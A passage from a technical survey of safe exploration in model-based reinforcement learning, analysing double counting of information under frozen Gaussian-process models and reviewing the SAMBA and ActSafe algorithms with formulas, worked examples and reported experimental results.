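The equation in the second step has the same form as in an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with known rewards. Dynamic programming can solve it in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, and extending the horizon no longer multiplies the number of cases. It differs from the exact recursion only in that q̃ on the right-hand side uses the current counts instead of the counts after the imagined transition.

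If c is the smallest total count for any state and action, the error is at most

|q − q̃| ≤ K/c²

where K depends on the number of states and on γ. Doubling the smallest count therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. The square arises because one extra transition has little effect on a belief that already rests on many. It changes the gain, weighted by the probability of that transition, by an amount of order 1/n². It also shifts the predicted probabilities by an amount of order 1/n, and these multiply later values that are themselves at most of order 1/c.

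The values shrink as the agent learns, so even a small absolute error can be large relative to them. Sun and colleagues also prove that the relative error goes to zero, at a rate of 1/c, if random actions could eventually take the agent from any state to any other. Under that condition, an agent that follows the algorithm tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The bound is weakest for an inexperienced agent with a long horizon, where exploration matters most. At the start c is small, and K grows quickly as γ approaches 1, so the bound permits large errors. For example, from counts of 1 and 1, a frozen model estimates the undiscounted information gain from ten tosses of the coin at 1.93 nats, more than twice the true 0.85. From counts of 10 and 10, the estimate is 0.24, compared with a true value of about 0.20.

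Safety constraints create another difficulty. If the agent must never try a certain action in a certain state, the count for that pair stays at its initial value, so c cannot rise above that value. The bound then stops improving unless the planner removes the forbidden pair from the problem. The result about relative error requires the same change and also requires the permitted states to remain connected.

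### How a frozen model counts the same information twice

The 1/c² bound is for counts and does not apply to a GP, but the GP formulas make the shortcut easy to test. Suppose the variance is 1 everywhere and the noise variance is 0.1. One observation has a gain of ½ ln 11, or 1.199 nats. A frozen model values any two observations at 2 × 1.199 = 2.398 nats. If ρ is the correlation between the values of f at the two points, the true total is

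½ ln(121 − 100ρ²)

| Correlation between the two points | True gain (nats) | Frozen sum (nats) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 2.398 | 2.398 | none |
| 0.5 | 2.282 | 2.398 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1.844 | 2.398 | 30% |
| 1 (same point) | 1.522 | 2.398 | 58% |

In the last row, the true gain is ½ ln 21. The first observation reduces the variance from 1 to 0.091, so the second adds only 0.323 nats.

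The overstatement matters because it is larger for paths that stay in one place. Suppose the agent can hover at one point for ten steps or visit ten unrelated points where the variance is slightly lower, at 0.9. Under the frozen model, hovering gains 11.99 nats and the tour gains 11.51, so the planner chooses to hover. Hovering actually gains ½ ln 101, or 2.31 nats, a fifth of what the tour would provide.

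Researchers who use the shortcut generally acknowledge the problem. *Actively Learning Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Buisson-Fenet, Solowjow and Trimpe, 2019) plans by summing the entropy of the GP's predictions along the path, and notes that the sum is only an upper bound on the entropy of the whole trajectory. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* explains that a correct total would have to include the model updates along the way. *Gaussian-Process-based Adaptive Tracking Control with Dynamic Active Learning for Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (2025) sums GP variances along a simulated drive and updates the GP only after the real vehicle has driven the route. Its planner therefore avoids ground covered on earlier drives, but the sum does not penalise a route that crosses itself.

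### Replanning after every step

The simplest remedy is to plan a whole trajectory, take only its first action, update the model and plan again. In the hovering example, the variance at the chosen point falls to 0.091 after one real observation. The agent then goes elsewhere under the next plan, so it wastes little if the other points are close by. But each new plan still uses a frozen model. If the hovering point were far away, the agent would travel there because of the inflated value, take one useful measurement and then travel back.

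Buisson-Fenet and colleagues compared this replanning method with one that carries out the whole plan before updating the model. They used five simulated systems and planned 10 or 15 steps ahead. Replanning gave a clearly lower average prediction error on a pendulum (1.4 against 2.5) and a somewhat lower one on a running robot called the half-cheetah (4.2 against 4.8). The differences were small on the other three systems, and carrying out the whole plan did slightly better on one of them, a two-link robot arm. Replanning took so much computation that they ran it only 10 times per system, compared with 100 times for the other methods.

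They also point out that an agent replanning at every step can keep switching plans, and if many plans have similar values, it may end up behaving much like a one-step agent. Carrying out whole plans avoids this, but the planning horizon then has to be short enough for the system's model to be updated often enough and long enough to keep the agent from being short-sighted.

Replanning also corrects the predicted path. These planners usually simulate the future with the GP's mean prediction, and the real system can drift away from it. *Active Learning of Flows from Curve Observations using Gaussian Processes* (Reichel and Hirche, 2026) points out that a plan may therefore include informative places that the agent cannot reach. One of the paper's methods uses an upper bound on this drift to limit the plan's length. The bound grows faster where the GP is uncertain, so the agent makes shorter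 plans in unfamiliar regions.

### Scoring the whole path at once

Another remedy is to calculate the information in all the planned observations together. If a path visits H inputs, let Σ be the H × H matrix of covariances between the values of f at those inputs, given the data so far. The joint gain is

½ ln det( I + Σ/σₙ² )

where det is the determinant. If the inputs are unrelated, Σ has zeros off the diagonal and the formula reduces to the frozen sum. Any correlation lowers the determinant, so the formula counts shared information only once. It gives the 1.522 and 2.398 nats in the table. For a known kernel and a given path it is exact, although the agent may still end up on a different path.

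The formula takes more work to evaluate and is much harder to maximise. Calculating the determinant takes on the order of H³ operations for every path the planner considers. The value of each input depends on all the others, so dynamic programming over states no longer works. The planner usually has to start from one path and improve it by small changes, which may lead to a local optimum.

Le and Nghiem (2021) show in *A Receding Horizon Approach for Simultaneous Active Learning and Control* that the computation can be fast enough for short plans. They report that earlier planners had replaced the joint score with a sum over individual steps to save computation. Their planner uses the log-determinant of Σ and repeatedly solves a simplified version of the problem around the current plan. On a simulated racing car, planning five steps of 0.2 seconds each, it took about 0.1 seconds per decision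 while learning on the track. Their score leaves out the noise term, so it falls to minus infinity if a path uses exactly the same input twice. With the formula above, the second observation would still add a small gain.

Data that this planner collected in an open area produced a more accurate model of the car's sideways and forward motion than data from random driving did. The average error for one of the two position coordinates was 0.050, compared with 0.139 for the model trained on random driving. The car completed its laps when it used the planner's model but hit the edge of the track when it used the other. This supports planning for information over driving at random, but Le and Nghiem did not test their planner against one with a frozen sum.

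Reichel and Hirche made such a comparison on a simulated mass on a spring with damping, repeating each test with 15 kernel settings. One planner added up frozen variances along the path. The other chose the path that would leave the least variance across the domain, given everything it would observe on the way. Both looked 20 steps ahead. The table shows the median reduction in model error, from an initial error of 13.4, when the agent started with no data.

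| Planner | Replans at every step | Carries out the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen sum of variances | 12.66 | 9.52 |
| Whole path considered together | 12.71 | 11.17 |

The two planners performed almost equally with replanning, but the second did better when the agent carried out whole plans. This is what we would expect if replanning corrects most of the double counting. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of double counting, because the second planner also valued what a path would reveal about places it does not visit.

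Replanning was not enough when the agent already had 100 measurements from the area around its starting point, and both planners had a median improvement below 0.05. In the best quarter of kernel settings, the whole-path planner with replanning improved by at least 3.01, compared with 0.07 for the frozen sum. The version that made longer plans in familiar regions had a median improvement of 4.76 with replanning. In this test, plan length mattered more for the typical setting than how the planner added up the information.

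Aoki and colleagues compared the two kinds of score in the same controller, which had ten seconds to drive a simulated vehicle across rough terrain to a goal. One version added up GP variances over all 80 steps of a path, and the other used the log-determinant at four points along it. With frequent model updates, the vehicle reached the goal in 92 of 135 runs with the sum and 88 with the log-determinant. With infrequent updates, the figures were 92 and 93. The log-determinant also took longer to compute. With frequent updates, its median time per decision was about 36 milliseconds, compared with 27 for the sum.

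Correcting the double counting therefore brought no benefit in this test, which measured success at a task rather than how much the vehicle learned. Neither version beat a controller that did no learning, which succeeded in 111 runs. The vehicle did better with a different score, which based the value of an early observation on how much it would reduce uncertainty later on the same path and gave more weight to paths that led towards the goal. It then succeeded in 124 runs with frequent updates and 129 with infrequent ones.

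Capone, Noske and colleagues (2020), in *Localized active learning of Gaussian process state space models*, make a similar case for planning ahead when the only aim is to learn. They observe that greedy exploration ignores how much the agent's next observations will reduce its uncertainty about places it reaches later, so it can lead the agent along paths that yield little information. Their planner accounts for this reduction and steers the system towards the most informative points.

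### Rewards that depend on the path

A third remedy changes the reinforcement learning problem itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a state does not depend on how the agent got there. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný et al., 2023) instead gives a whole trajectory a reward F that has diminishing returns, such as the joint information gain. The reward for visiting a state s is then its marginal gain, F(path so far with s added) − F(path so far). Returning to a familiar place adds little, and the marginal gains along a path add up to F.

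The agent could handle such rewards with standard methods if each state included a record of everywhere it had been, but the number of states would then grow exponentially. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible reward, even if the agent knows exactly where each action leads. The proof relies on the known difficulty of finding the most valuable path of limited length through a network. A follow-up, *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025), restates the result.

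The 63% guarantee for one-step choice therefore has no general counterpart for trajectories. Planning ahead lets the agent consider paths that a one-step rule would miss, but it is not guaranteed to find a good one in every environment.

Prajapat and colleagues' algorithm, SUBPO, looks for good policies by trial and error in a simulator. It runs the current policy, records the marginal gain at each step, and credits each action with all the marginal gains that follow it. It then makes actions with high credit more likely. A version of this method recovers the 63% guarantee in the special case where the agent can move from any state to almost any other in one step, which gives it most of the freedom that the greedy theorem assumes.

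In other environments, SUBPO's guarantee depends on how steeply returns diminish. SUBPO achieves at least a share 1 − c of the optimum, where c now stands for the curvature of F, the largest fraction of a state's value that earlier visits can remove. This guarantee is weak if the agent can stay in one place. With a variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the first observation at a point gives 1.199 nats and the tenth gives 0.052. The curvature is then at least 0.957, so the guaranteed share is at most about 4% of the optimum.

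SUBPO performed much better than this in simulations. In one, a drone had to choose a path that would reveal as much as possible about the density of gorilla nests in a sanctuary, with a GP as the model. Prajapat and colleagues compared SUBPO with an otherwise identical method that gave each state the reward it would earn on its own, which amounts to planning with a frozen model. That method got stuck in a region of high uncertainty, much like the hovering agent, while SUBPO collected information along the whole path. This comparison isolates the effect of double counting better than the others because both methods planned full trajectories and learned in the same way. However, neither method updated the GP and replanned during a path, which is the usual way to correct for a frozen model.

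Even when the reward depends on the path, the agent remembers the path only if its policy takes the history as input. In a simulated building with two rooms joined by a corridor, a SUBPO policy that used only the current position and time explored mainly one side, while a version that also used the path history learned to explore the other room as well. The history-based policy also did slightly better on a task with several groups of items to collect. On the gorilla task, the simpler policy did just as well and needed fewer simulated runs, because there were far fewer possible policies to search.

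## SAMBA: discounted exploration with a limit on risk

SAMBA combines a discounted exploration objective with a CVaR constraint. It trains a single policy to perform a task well, visit states that are useful for learning, and keep the average of its worst safety outcomes below a limit. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues released it in 2020 and published a journal version with more tasks and repetitions in 2022. In their experiments, adding the exploration term made the final policies somewhat safer, but the experiments don't show whether looking ahead was the reason.

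### One round of learning

SAMBA builds on PILCO, an algorithm from 2011 that fits a GP to a system's dynamics and improves its policy inside that model. Each round of SAMBA has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy on the real system and adds what it observes to its data. The first policy is random.
2. It refits the GP to all the data.
3. It simulates many trajectories by drawing each next state from the GP's prediction, and calculates a task cost, a safety cost and an exploration score at every step.
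4. It adjusts the policy to improve the totals, then repeats steps 3 and 4 many times before returning to the real system.

The agent therefore trains mostly in simulation. In the two pendulum tasks, each round added 30 real steps to the data, while every training epoch used 30,000 simulated ones. The agent can enter an unsafe region in simulation without doing damage. However, the GP is not updated during steps 3 and 4, which leads to the double counting described earlier.

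The policy is a neural network that takes the current state as input and has two hidden layers of 32 units. After each batch of simulations, the agent makes an action more likely if it led to better totals than usual. Two other networks, called critics, estimate the usual totals by predicting the discounted task cost and exploration score from each state. SAMBA also limits how far one update can change the policy, a technique taken from the widely used algorithm PPO.

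### Two objectives and a limit

For a trajectory τ that passes through the inputs z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, SAMBA calculates three discounted totals:

J(τ) = Σ γᵗ c(zₜ)  (task cost)

Z(τ) = Σ γᵗ ζ(zₜ)  (exploration score)

C(τ) = Σ γᵗ l(zₜ)  (safety cost)

The agent looks for a policy that makes E[J] small and E[Z] large, subject to

CVaR(C) ≤ d

All three totals use the same γ, so changing it would alter how far ahead the agent considers task costs and dangers, as well as useful data.

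The agent can estimate CVaR from its simulations. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived the formula given earlier and showed how to apply it to q samples:

CVaR(C) ≈ min over ν of { ν + Σₖ max(Cₖ − ν, 0) / (q(1 − α)) }

Suppose that seven of ten simulated trajectories have no safety cost and the other three have costs of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. With α = 0.8, the formula gives a CVaR of 0.06, the average of the two highest costs. The average over all ten is 0.014. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues list a limit of 0.025 for the pendulum tasks, so this policy would meet that limit if it applied to expected cost, but it would fail the CVaR constraint.

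The minimising ν is the cost at which the worst outcomes begin, and in the example any value from 0.02 to 0.04 is a minimiser. SAMBA holds ν fixed while it updates the policy, so only trajectories whose cost exceeds ν affect the gradient of the risk estimate. At α = 0.95, these would be about 50 of the 1,000 trajectories in a batch of 30,000 steps. The papers state only that α lay between 0.5 and 1, so the estimate could cover anything from the worst half of outcomes to a tiny fraction of them.

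To enforce the limit, SAMBA uses a Lagrange multiplier η, a number that turns any excess risk into a penalty. The policy then minimises

λ E[J] − (1 − λ) E[Z] + η (CVaR(C) − d)

where λ is the weight on the task. In a convex problem, the right η would give the exact solution to the constrained problem. Training a neural network is not convex, so Cowen-Rivers and colleagues have no such guarantee, and they adjust η during training by a rule of thumb.

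*Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) uses a planner instead of a multiplier. The planner simulates many sequences of actions, keeps those with the lowest predicted safety cost, and then takes the one with the highest reward.

Both methods depend on the accuracy of the model. SAMBA's constraint applies to simulated trajectories, so a policy can satisfy it in the GP and still violate it on the real system. The simulation accounts for some of this error because the GP's predictions are more spread out where data are scarce. If data are scarce near a hazard, some simulated trajectories will enter it and raise the CVaR, which makes the agent more cautious whatever exploration score it uses.

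### Weighting the task against exploration

In the 2020 version, the agent recalculates λ at every update. It uses a rule that Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted for neural networks that learn several tasks at once. Let a be the gradient of E[J] and b the gradient of −E[Z]. A small step against a reduces the task cost, and a small step against b increases the exploration total. The rule chooses the λ that makes the combined gradient, m = λa + (1 − λ)b, as short as possible:

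λ = (b − a)ᵀb / ‖a − b‖²

If the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the agent uses the nearer end of the range.

When λ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the shortest m is perpendicular to a − b. Its inner product with each gradient then equals ‖m‖², so a small step in the direction −m improves both objectives at the same rate. If m is zero, no direction improves both objectives.

Suppose a = (2, 0) and b = (−1, 1), so the two objectives partly conflict. The rule gives λ = 0.4 and m = (0.2, 0.6), which has an inner product of 0.4 with each gradient. A fixed λ of 0.9 would give m = (1.7, 0.1), which has an inner product of 3.4 with a and −1.6 with b. That step would improve the task much faster but make exploration worse.

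The rule does not cover safety. SAMBA adds the gradient of the risk penalty afterwards, so the full update may still worsen either objective. The detailed algorithm in the 2020 paper also omits the minus sign on the exploration gradient, so implementers should check the signs. In this example, the missing sign leads to λ = 0 and a step that worsens task performance.

In the journal version, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues fix λ at 0.9. They also tried the automatic rule but kept the constant because it performed well. The two versions report almost the same results on the tasks they share, so they provide little evidence for or against the rule.

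### The leave-one-out score

An entropy-based score was highest mostly in the unsafe regions of the maps described earlier. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues therefore wanted a score that is high close to the existing data. Their leave-one-out score is the average change in the prediction at an input z when one of the n training points is removed:

ζ(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ KL( p(f(z) | D₋ᵢ) ‖ p(f(z) | D) )

D is the full set of data, D₋ᵢ is the same set without point i, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both predictions are Gaussian, so each term is

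KL = ½ [ (μ − μᵢ)²/σ² + σᵢ²/σ² − ln(σᵢ²/σ²) − 1 ]

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance at z with all the data, and μᵢ and σᵢ² are the same quantities without point i. The first term inside the brackets measures the change in the mean, and the rest measures the change in the variance. Far from all the data, removing a point changes nothing and the score is zero.

The running example shows how much this differs from information gain. Suppose the agent's single observation equaled the GP's prior mean. Removing that observation would return the variance to 3 everywhere.

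| Input | Information gain from another observation (nats) | Leave-one-out score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Already observed | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Neighbouring | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Distant | 0.69 | 0 |

The two scores rank the inputs in opposite orders. The leave-one-out score also depends on what the agent measured. If the observation had been 1 above the prior mean, its scores for the first two inputs would have been 1.18 and 0.04, while the information gains would have stayed the same.

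Cowen-Rivers and colleagues interpret the score as a proxy for how much a new observation at z would reveal about the outputs at the training points, whereas entropy reflects the uncertainty at z itself. Their score may not measure information about the environment, since it is lowest where the agent knows least.

Calculated naively, the score would require a new GP fit for each missing point, and the computation would grow as n⁴. SAMBA avoids this by reusing the inverse matrix from the full fit, A = (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹. If aᵢ is the i-th row of A (written as a column), aᵢᵢ is its diagonal entry and κ(z) is the vector of kernel values between z and the data, then

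σᵢ² = σ² + (κ(z)ᵀaᵢ)² / aᵢᵢ

A similar formula gives the mean, and the computation then grows as n³, the same rate as fitting the GP itself.

The bootstrap variant splits the data at random into two halves, measures the divergence between their predictions in both directions, and averages the two values. It repeats this for several splits. Far from the data, both halves give the prior prediction, so this score is low there too. The leave-one-out score led to better-behaved exploration in the paper's tests, and the main version of SAMBA uses it.

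### The assumption that most data are safe

Both scores depend only on the data and the kernel and include no measure of danger, so they can steer the agent towards safety only if most of the data come from safe places. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues explicitly assume that safe transitions outnumber unsafe ones at every model update.

They also acknowledge that it does not hold in general, because a policy that only minimises task cost may pass through unsafe states. The CVaR constraint is meant to make it hold. A policy that satisfies the constraint should collect mostly safe data, which raises the score in safe regions and draws later policies there.

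This reasoning has a weak point early in training. The first data come from a random policy, before the constraint has any effect, and the constraint then relies on a model fitted to those data. If the early trajectories often enter an unsafe region, the score will be high there and the exploration term will pull the agent back into it. Only the constraint and the task cost can then counteract that pull.

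The assumption was probably easy to meet on the simulated pendulum, where the unsafe region covers only 10 degrees of a full circle. In the journal version, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues trained GPs on 20, 40 and 100 points from random trajectories, then calculated both kinds of score at 20,000 new points. The leave-one-out score favoured points away from the unsafe region. Entropy favoured points inside it, and more strongly with more data. The variance formula predicts the same pattern.

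### The argument for looking ahead

SAMBA adds up its scores over the whole trajectory, and Cowen-Rivers and colleagues give a safety reason for this. They argue that the action with the most immediate information gain may eventually lead the agent to unsafe states, which they equate with low-scoring states. An agent that counts later scores would therefore avoid that action.

Suppose one action scores 0.5 now but leads to a region without data, where every later score is zero. Another scores 0.2 now and 0.2 at each of the next 29 steps. A one-step agent takes the first action. With γ = 0.95, the second action's discounted scores add up to about 3.1, so a planner takes the second.

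This part of the argument is sound, but it shows only that the planner avoids states with low scores. It assumes that these states are unsafe because it assumes that most data are safe. An unvisited stretch of empty floor also has a low score, so the planner would avoid it too. An unsafe region that the agent has already entered many times could have a high score and attract the planner.

The protection also depends on the choice of score. If the agent added up information gain instead, the region without data would increase the total, and planning ahead could make the dangerous action more attractive. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues support planning ahead by citing earlier work on exploration without safety constraints, including that of Buisson-Fenet and colleagues, in which longer horizons produced better models.

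### How the experiments worked

The 2020 paper tested SAMBA on three simulated tasks with three random seeds each. The agent had to swing up a pendulum, control a cart carrying a double pendulum (the cart-pole task), or move a robot arm to a target. Trajectories had at most 30 steps. The discount factor was 0.95 for the cart-pole and 0.99 for the other two tasks, so the thirtieth step kept 23% of its undiscounted value in the cart-pole task and 75% in the others.

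The pendulum was unsafe when its angle was between 20 and 30 degrees. The safety cost applied over a wider range, from −25 to 75 degrees, and rose towards the middle. If the angle is measured from upright, as in the similar task that Paolo and colleagues use, this range includes the balanced position, so even a successful policy would have some safety cost. The robot arm's unsafe region was halfway between its starting position and the target.

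The journal version used five seeds and added two tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments. In both, a robot had to reach a goal on the far side of a circular hazard. This version gives the maximum trajectory length as 30 steps in one place and 100 in another.

The most useful comparisons are with two simpler learners. PPILCO is the authors' adaptation of PILCO, and has neither a safety constraint nor an exploration term. SPPILCO adds the CVaR constraint, so it is SAMBA without the exploration term. The journal version calls it "SAMBA (w/o active learning)" and reports these results, all in thousands:

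| Task | Learner | Real steps used | Safety cost in training | Unsafe steps in evaluation | Safety cost in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPILCO | 2 | 0.04 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Pendulum | SPPILCO | 1.8 | 0.02 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Pendulum | SAMBA | 1.6 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Cart-pole | PPILCO | 6 | 0.097 | 7.1 | 33 |
| Cart-pole | SPPILCO | 6 | 0.062 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Cart-pole | SAMBA | 5 | 0.052 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
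| Robot arm | PPILCO | 5 | 0.49 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Robot arm | SPPILCO | 5 | 0.38 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Robot arm | SAMBA | 5 | 0.21 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The only note on units is that the data are "scaled by 10³". The real steps are clearly in thousands. The unsafe steps probably are too, because each evaluation lasted 10,000 steps and the highest figure for any learner is 10. If so, adding exploration on the cart-pole cut the real steps from 6,000 to 5,000 and the unsafe steps in evaluation from 1,200 to 850. The 2020 paper gives the same figures for both, and its other results for these learners differ only slightly.

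### What the exploration term added

SAMBA's largest advantage was over methods that learn without a model. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues stopped training those after a million real steps, hundreds of times as many as SAMBA used. But PPILCO also needed only 2,000 to 6,000 steps on these three tasks, so most of this reduction in steps comes from using a GP model.

Most of the improvement in safety over PPILCO comes from the constraint. On the cart-pole, adding the constraint reduced the unsafe steps from 7,100 to 1,200, and adding exploration removed another 350. The constraint also accounts for most of the reduction on the pendulum and the robot arm. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues report that the exploration term without the constraint performed very similarly to PPILCO. This fits their reasoning that the score guides the agent towards safety only when the constraint keeps most of the data safe.

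The effect of exploration on safety during training varied by task. On the cart-pole, exploration left the safety cost per real step about the same, so the total fell only because SAMBA needed fewer steps. On the robot arm, both learners used 5,000 steps, and exploration reduced the cost from 380 to 210. The reductions were largest in Safety Gym, from 130 to 10 on one task and from 560 to 40 on the other, with 200 fewer real steps on each.

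Cowen-Rivers and colleagues also checked whether the final policies met limits of 0.25 on the cart-pole and 0.75 on the robot arm. SAMBA met the limit for both expected cost and CVaR in each task. SPPILCO exceeded it for both measures on the cart-pole and for CVaR on the robot arm. These limits are much higher than the 0.025 and 0.017 listed for training, and the two sets may be on different scales.

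The extra safety came with a lower return on the robot arm, where SAMBA averaged −2.27, the lowest of all the learners, compared with −0.57 for SPPILCO. All the policies still reached the target. The authors acknowledge that staying close to familiar data can make an agent too cautious to learn a task well. They give the example of a humanoid robot learning to stand, walk and then run, which may require bold exploration outside the data.

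The smaller differences may also not be reliable, because the results above are averages over three or five seeds, without a measure of variation. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues report significance tests only for the Safety Gym tasks. Paolo and colleagues later tested several learners on a pendulum with the same unsafe region, but did not include SAMBA.

The main difference between SAMBA and SPPILCO is whether they explore at all, so comparing them cannot show whether planning exploration over a trajectory is better than choosing one step at a time. No reported run used a discount of γ = 0. SAMBA tests values from 0.95 to 0.99 and reports that the choice did not harm safety, but all of these values give substantial weight to later steps. A run with γ = 0 would not settle the question either, because the agent would also ignore future task costs and dangers. A proper test would change only the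 discount on the exploration score.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of the choice of score either. The learning results do not include a version of SAMBA that uses entropy or information gain, so the direct evidence that the leave-one-out score is safer comes from the maps.

### Remaining violations and later methods

SAMBA reduces violations but does not eliminate them. If the unsafe-step counts are in thousands, its final policies spent between 8.5% and 15% of evaluation steps in unsafe states across the five tasks. The authors accept this in exchange for needing no safe starting policy, and note that a CVaR constraint allows some violations by design.

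*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with SAMBA, has a stricter goal, that every trajectory stay within its safety budget with probability one. Sootla and colleagues note that a policy which sees only the current state may be too limited for a constrained problem. Suppose that two trajectories reach the same state, but one has already used most of its budget. SAMBA's policy has to treat them alike, although more caution would be useful in the one with less budget left.

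 Their solution is to add the remaining budget, b, to the state. It starts at d and changes at each step by

bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − l(zₜ)) / γ

The policy can then act more carefully as b approaches zero, and the agent receives a large penalty once b becomes negative. This works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, including ones that avoid the limited scalability of GPs. Sootla and colleagues mention that limitation as a drawback of methods like SAMBA. Their own objective contains only the task cost and this penalty, with no score for exploration.

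Vignola and colleagues also use no separate exploration bonus. Their agent explores through a constraint on epistemic uncertainty and must satisfy the safety constraint under each of a finite set of sampled dynamics models.

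## Planning informative trajectories inside a certified safe set

SAMBA's exploration score both guides learning and keeps the agent close to familiar data. ActSafe, introduced by As and colleagues in 2024, separates these two functions. Its objective rewards uncertainty along the whole trajectory, while a separate, pessimistic constraint enforces safety. The agent seeks the least familiar states it can reach using only policies from a certified safe set.

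### How ActSafe certifies a policy

ActSafe starts from its known safe policies and repeats five steps in every episode:

1. Fit a GP to all the data and keep every function f that satisfies |fⱼ(z) − μⱼ(z)| ≤ β σⱼ(z) at every input z and for every state coordinate j. A function must also have passed this test in all earlier episodes. The functions that remain are the plausible models.
2. Calculate the worst-case cost of each policy in the safe set, P(π) = max J_c(π, f) over all plausible models f. Here J_c(π, f) is the expected total cost of an episode if f were the true dynamics.
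3. Add a new policy π to the safe set if it is close enough to some policy π′ already in the set, which means that P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.
4. From the safe set, choose the policy that maximises E[ Σ ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ], the GP's standard deviations summed over all T steps of the episode.
5. Run that policy on the real system and add the observations to the data.

The distance D(π, π′) in step 3 is an upper limit on how much the cost of π can exceed the cost of π′ on the real system. It depends on how much the two policies' actions differ and on how sharply the cost and the next state can change with the action.

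Suppose the limit d is 10 and the only certified policy has a true cost of 5. At first the GP is so uncertain that this policy's worst-case cost across plausible models is 9, and the agent can add only policies within a distance of 1. After a few episodes of running only certified policies, the worst-case cost falls to 6, and the agent can add policies up to a distance of 4. The safe set grows because the agent has learned more about the policies already inside it.

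In step 4, the agent also has to choose a model to predict where a policy will lead. ActSafe uses the plausible model under which the policy encounters the most uncertainty. It is therefore optimistic about how much information a policy will gather but pessimistic about the policy's safety, and it may evaluate one policy with two different models of the same system.

The objective has no discount, since every episode has a fixed length. It also keeps the model frozen while planning, so it counts some information twice. After a set number of episodes, the agent stops exploring and maximises the task reward within the safe set it has built.

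### How model error affects the predicted cost

The sum of standard deviations in step 4 has a second use. As and colleagues prove that it limits how wrong the predicted cost of a policy can be. If f* is the true dynamics, f is any plausible model, m is the number of state coordinates and C_max is the highest possible cost of one step, then

|J_c(π, f) − J_c(π, f*)| ≤ T · C_max · (1 + √m) · (β/σₙ) · E[ Σ ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ]

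The factor T appears because an error at one step puts the agent in the wrong state for the rest of the episode, and each remaining step can add as much as C_max to the cost. The noise σₙ is in the denominator because small model errors matter less when the noise is large. If gusts of wind already scatter a drone by half a metre, a one-centimetre prediction error hardly changes the distribution of where it might end up.

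This inequality gives a safety reason to plan whole trajectories. Once the sum is small for even the most uncertain trajectory in the safe set, the agent can accurately predict the cost of every policy in the set. Low uncertainty at the next input doesn't guarantee this, because a policy's cost depends on every state it visits.

The inequality can be very loose. One example is a system with one state coordinate, 30 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and β = 2. If the GP's standard deviation is 1% of the noise at every step, the limit on the error is 36, although no episode can cost more than 30. The standard deviation has to fall to 0.1% of the noise before the limit drops to 3.6.

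### The guarantee and the length of an episode

Besides a safe initial policy, the theorem behind ActSafe assumes continuous policies and Gaussian noise. The dynamics and the cost must be smooth, meaning that a small change in input never causes a sudden jump in either. The model must also be calibrated, which means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics stay within the GP's confidence bounds at all inputs and in all episodes. For a GP, this holds if the kernel suits the true dynamics and the designers know a limit on how complex those dynamics are.

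Besides the guarantee on expected cost, the theorem states how many exploration episodes n are enough to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best:

n / (Γₙ β⁴) ≥ K · (H + 1) · T⁶ / ε²

Γₙ is the most information the agent could gain from its measurements, H is the number of times the safe set has to expand, and K collects the remaining constants. "Best" refers only to policies the agent can reach through H expansions. A better policy may exist beyond an unsafe gap, but the agent will not find it.

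The sixth power of T comes from two results. After N episodes, the largest sum of standard deviations in the safe set is at most of order T²/√N. The bound on the cost error is larger by a factor of T, which makes it of order T³/√N, so bringing it below ε requires N of order T⁶/ε². Doubling the episode length T raises the number of episodes needed for the guarantee at least 64-fold, and halving ε raises it at least fourfold.

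These numbers of episodes are sufficient, but the experiments needed far fewer. The formula still shows that long trajectories have a drawback in this theory. They let the agent reach more distant information, but they also give model errors more time to affect the cost.

### Experiments with Gaussian processes

Maintaining the exact safe set is impractical when states and actions are continuous, so in their experiments As and colleagues checked each candidate action sequence by simulating random trajectories from the GP. They treated the highest cost among these trajectories as the worst case and heavily penalized the sequence if that cost exceeded the limit. A finite sample can miss the worst plausible model, so the theorem does not strictly cover this version.

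ActSafe was tested on a pendulum with a limit on its angular speed and on a cart-pole with a limit on the cart's distance from the centre. Each agent explored for ten episodes, then had to use its learned model to plan how to swing the pole upright. The baselines were a version of ActSafe that planned with only the GP's mean, ignoring its uncertainty, and OPAX, the algorithm from *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, which also seeks uncertainty along whole trajectories but has no safety constraint.

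ActSafe incurred no safety cost during learning, while the other two methods did. The version without pessimism is the more useful comparison because it shows that a safety constraint is not enough if the agent relies on its best estimate of the dynamics. ActSafe's caution also led to a lower reward on the swing-up task than either of the other methods earned.

However, staying inside a safe set does not always slow learning. On a harder cart-pole task, where the agent earned a reward only when the pole was upright and the cart was near the centre, a neural-network version of ActSafe learned the task after a million steps of exploration. OPAX failed after a million steps but succeeded after 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, OPAX took longer because it had a larger region to explore, much of it unsafe and irrelevant to the task.

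### Camera images and the need for calibration

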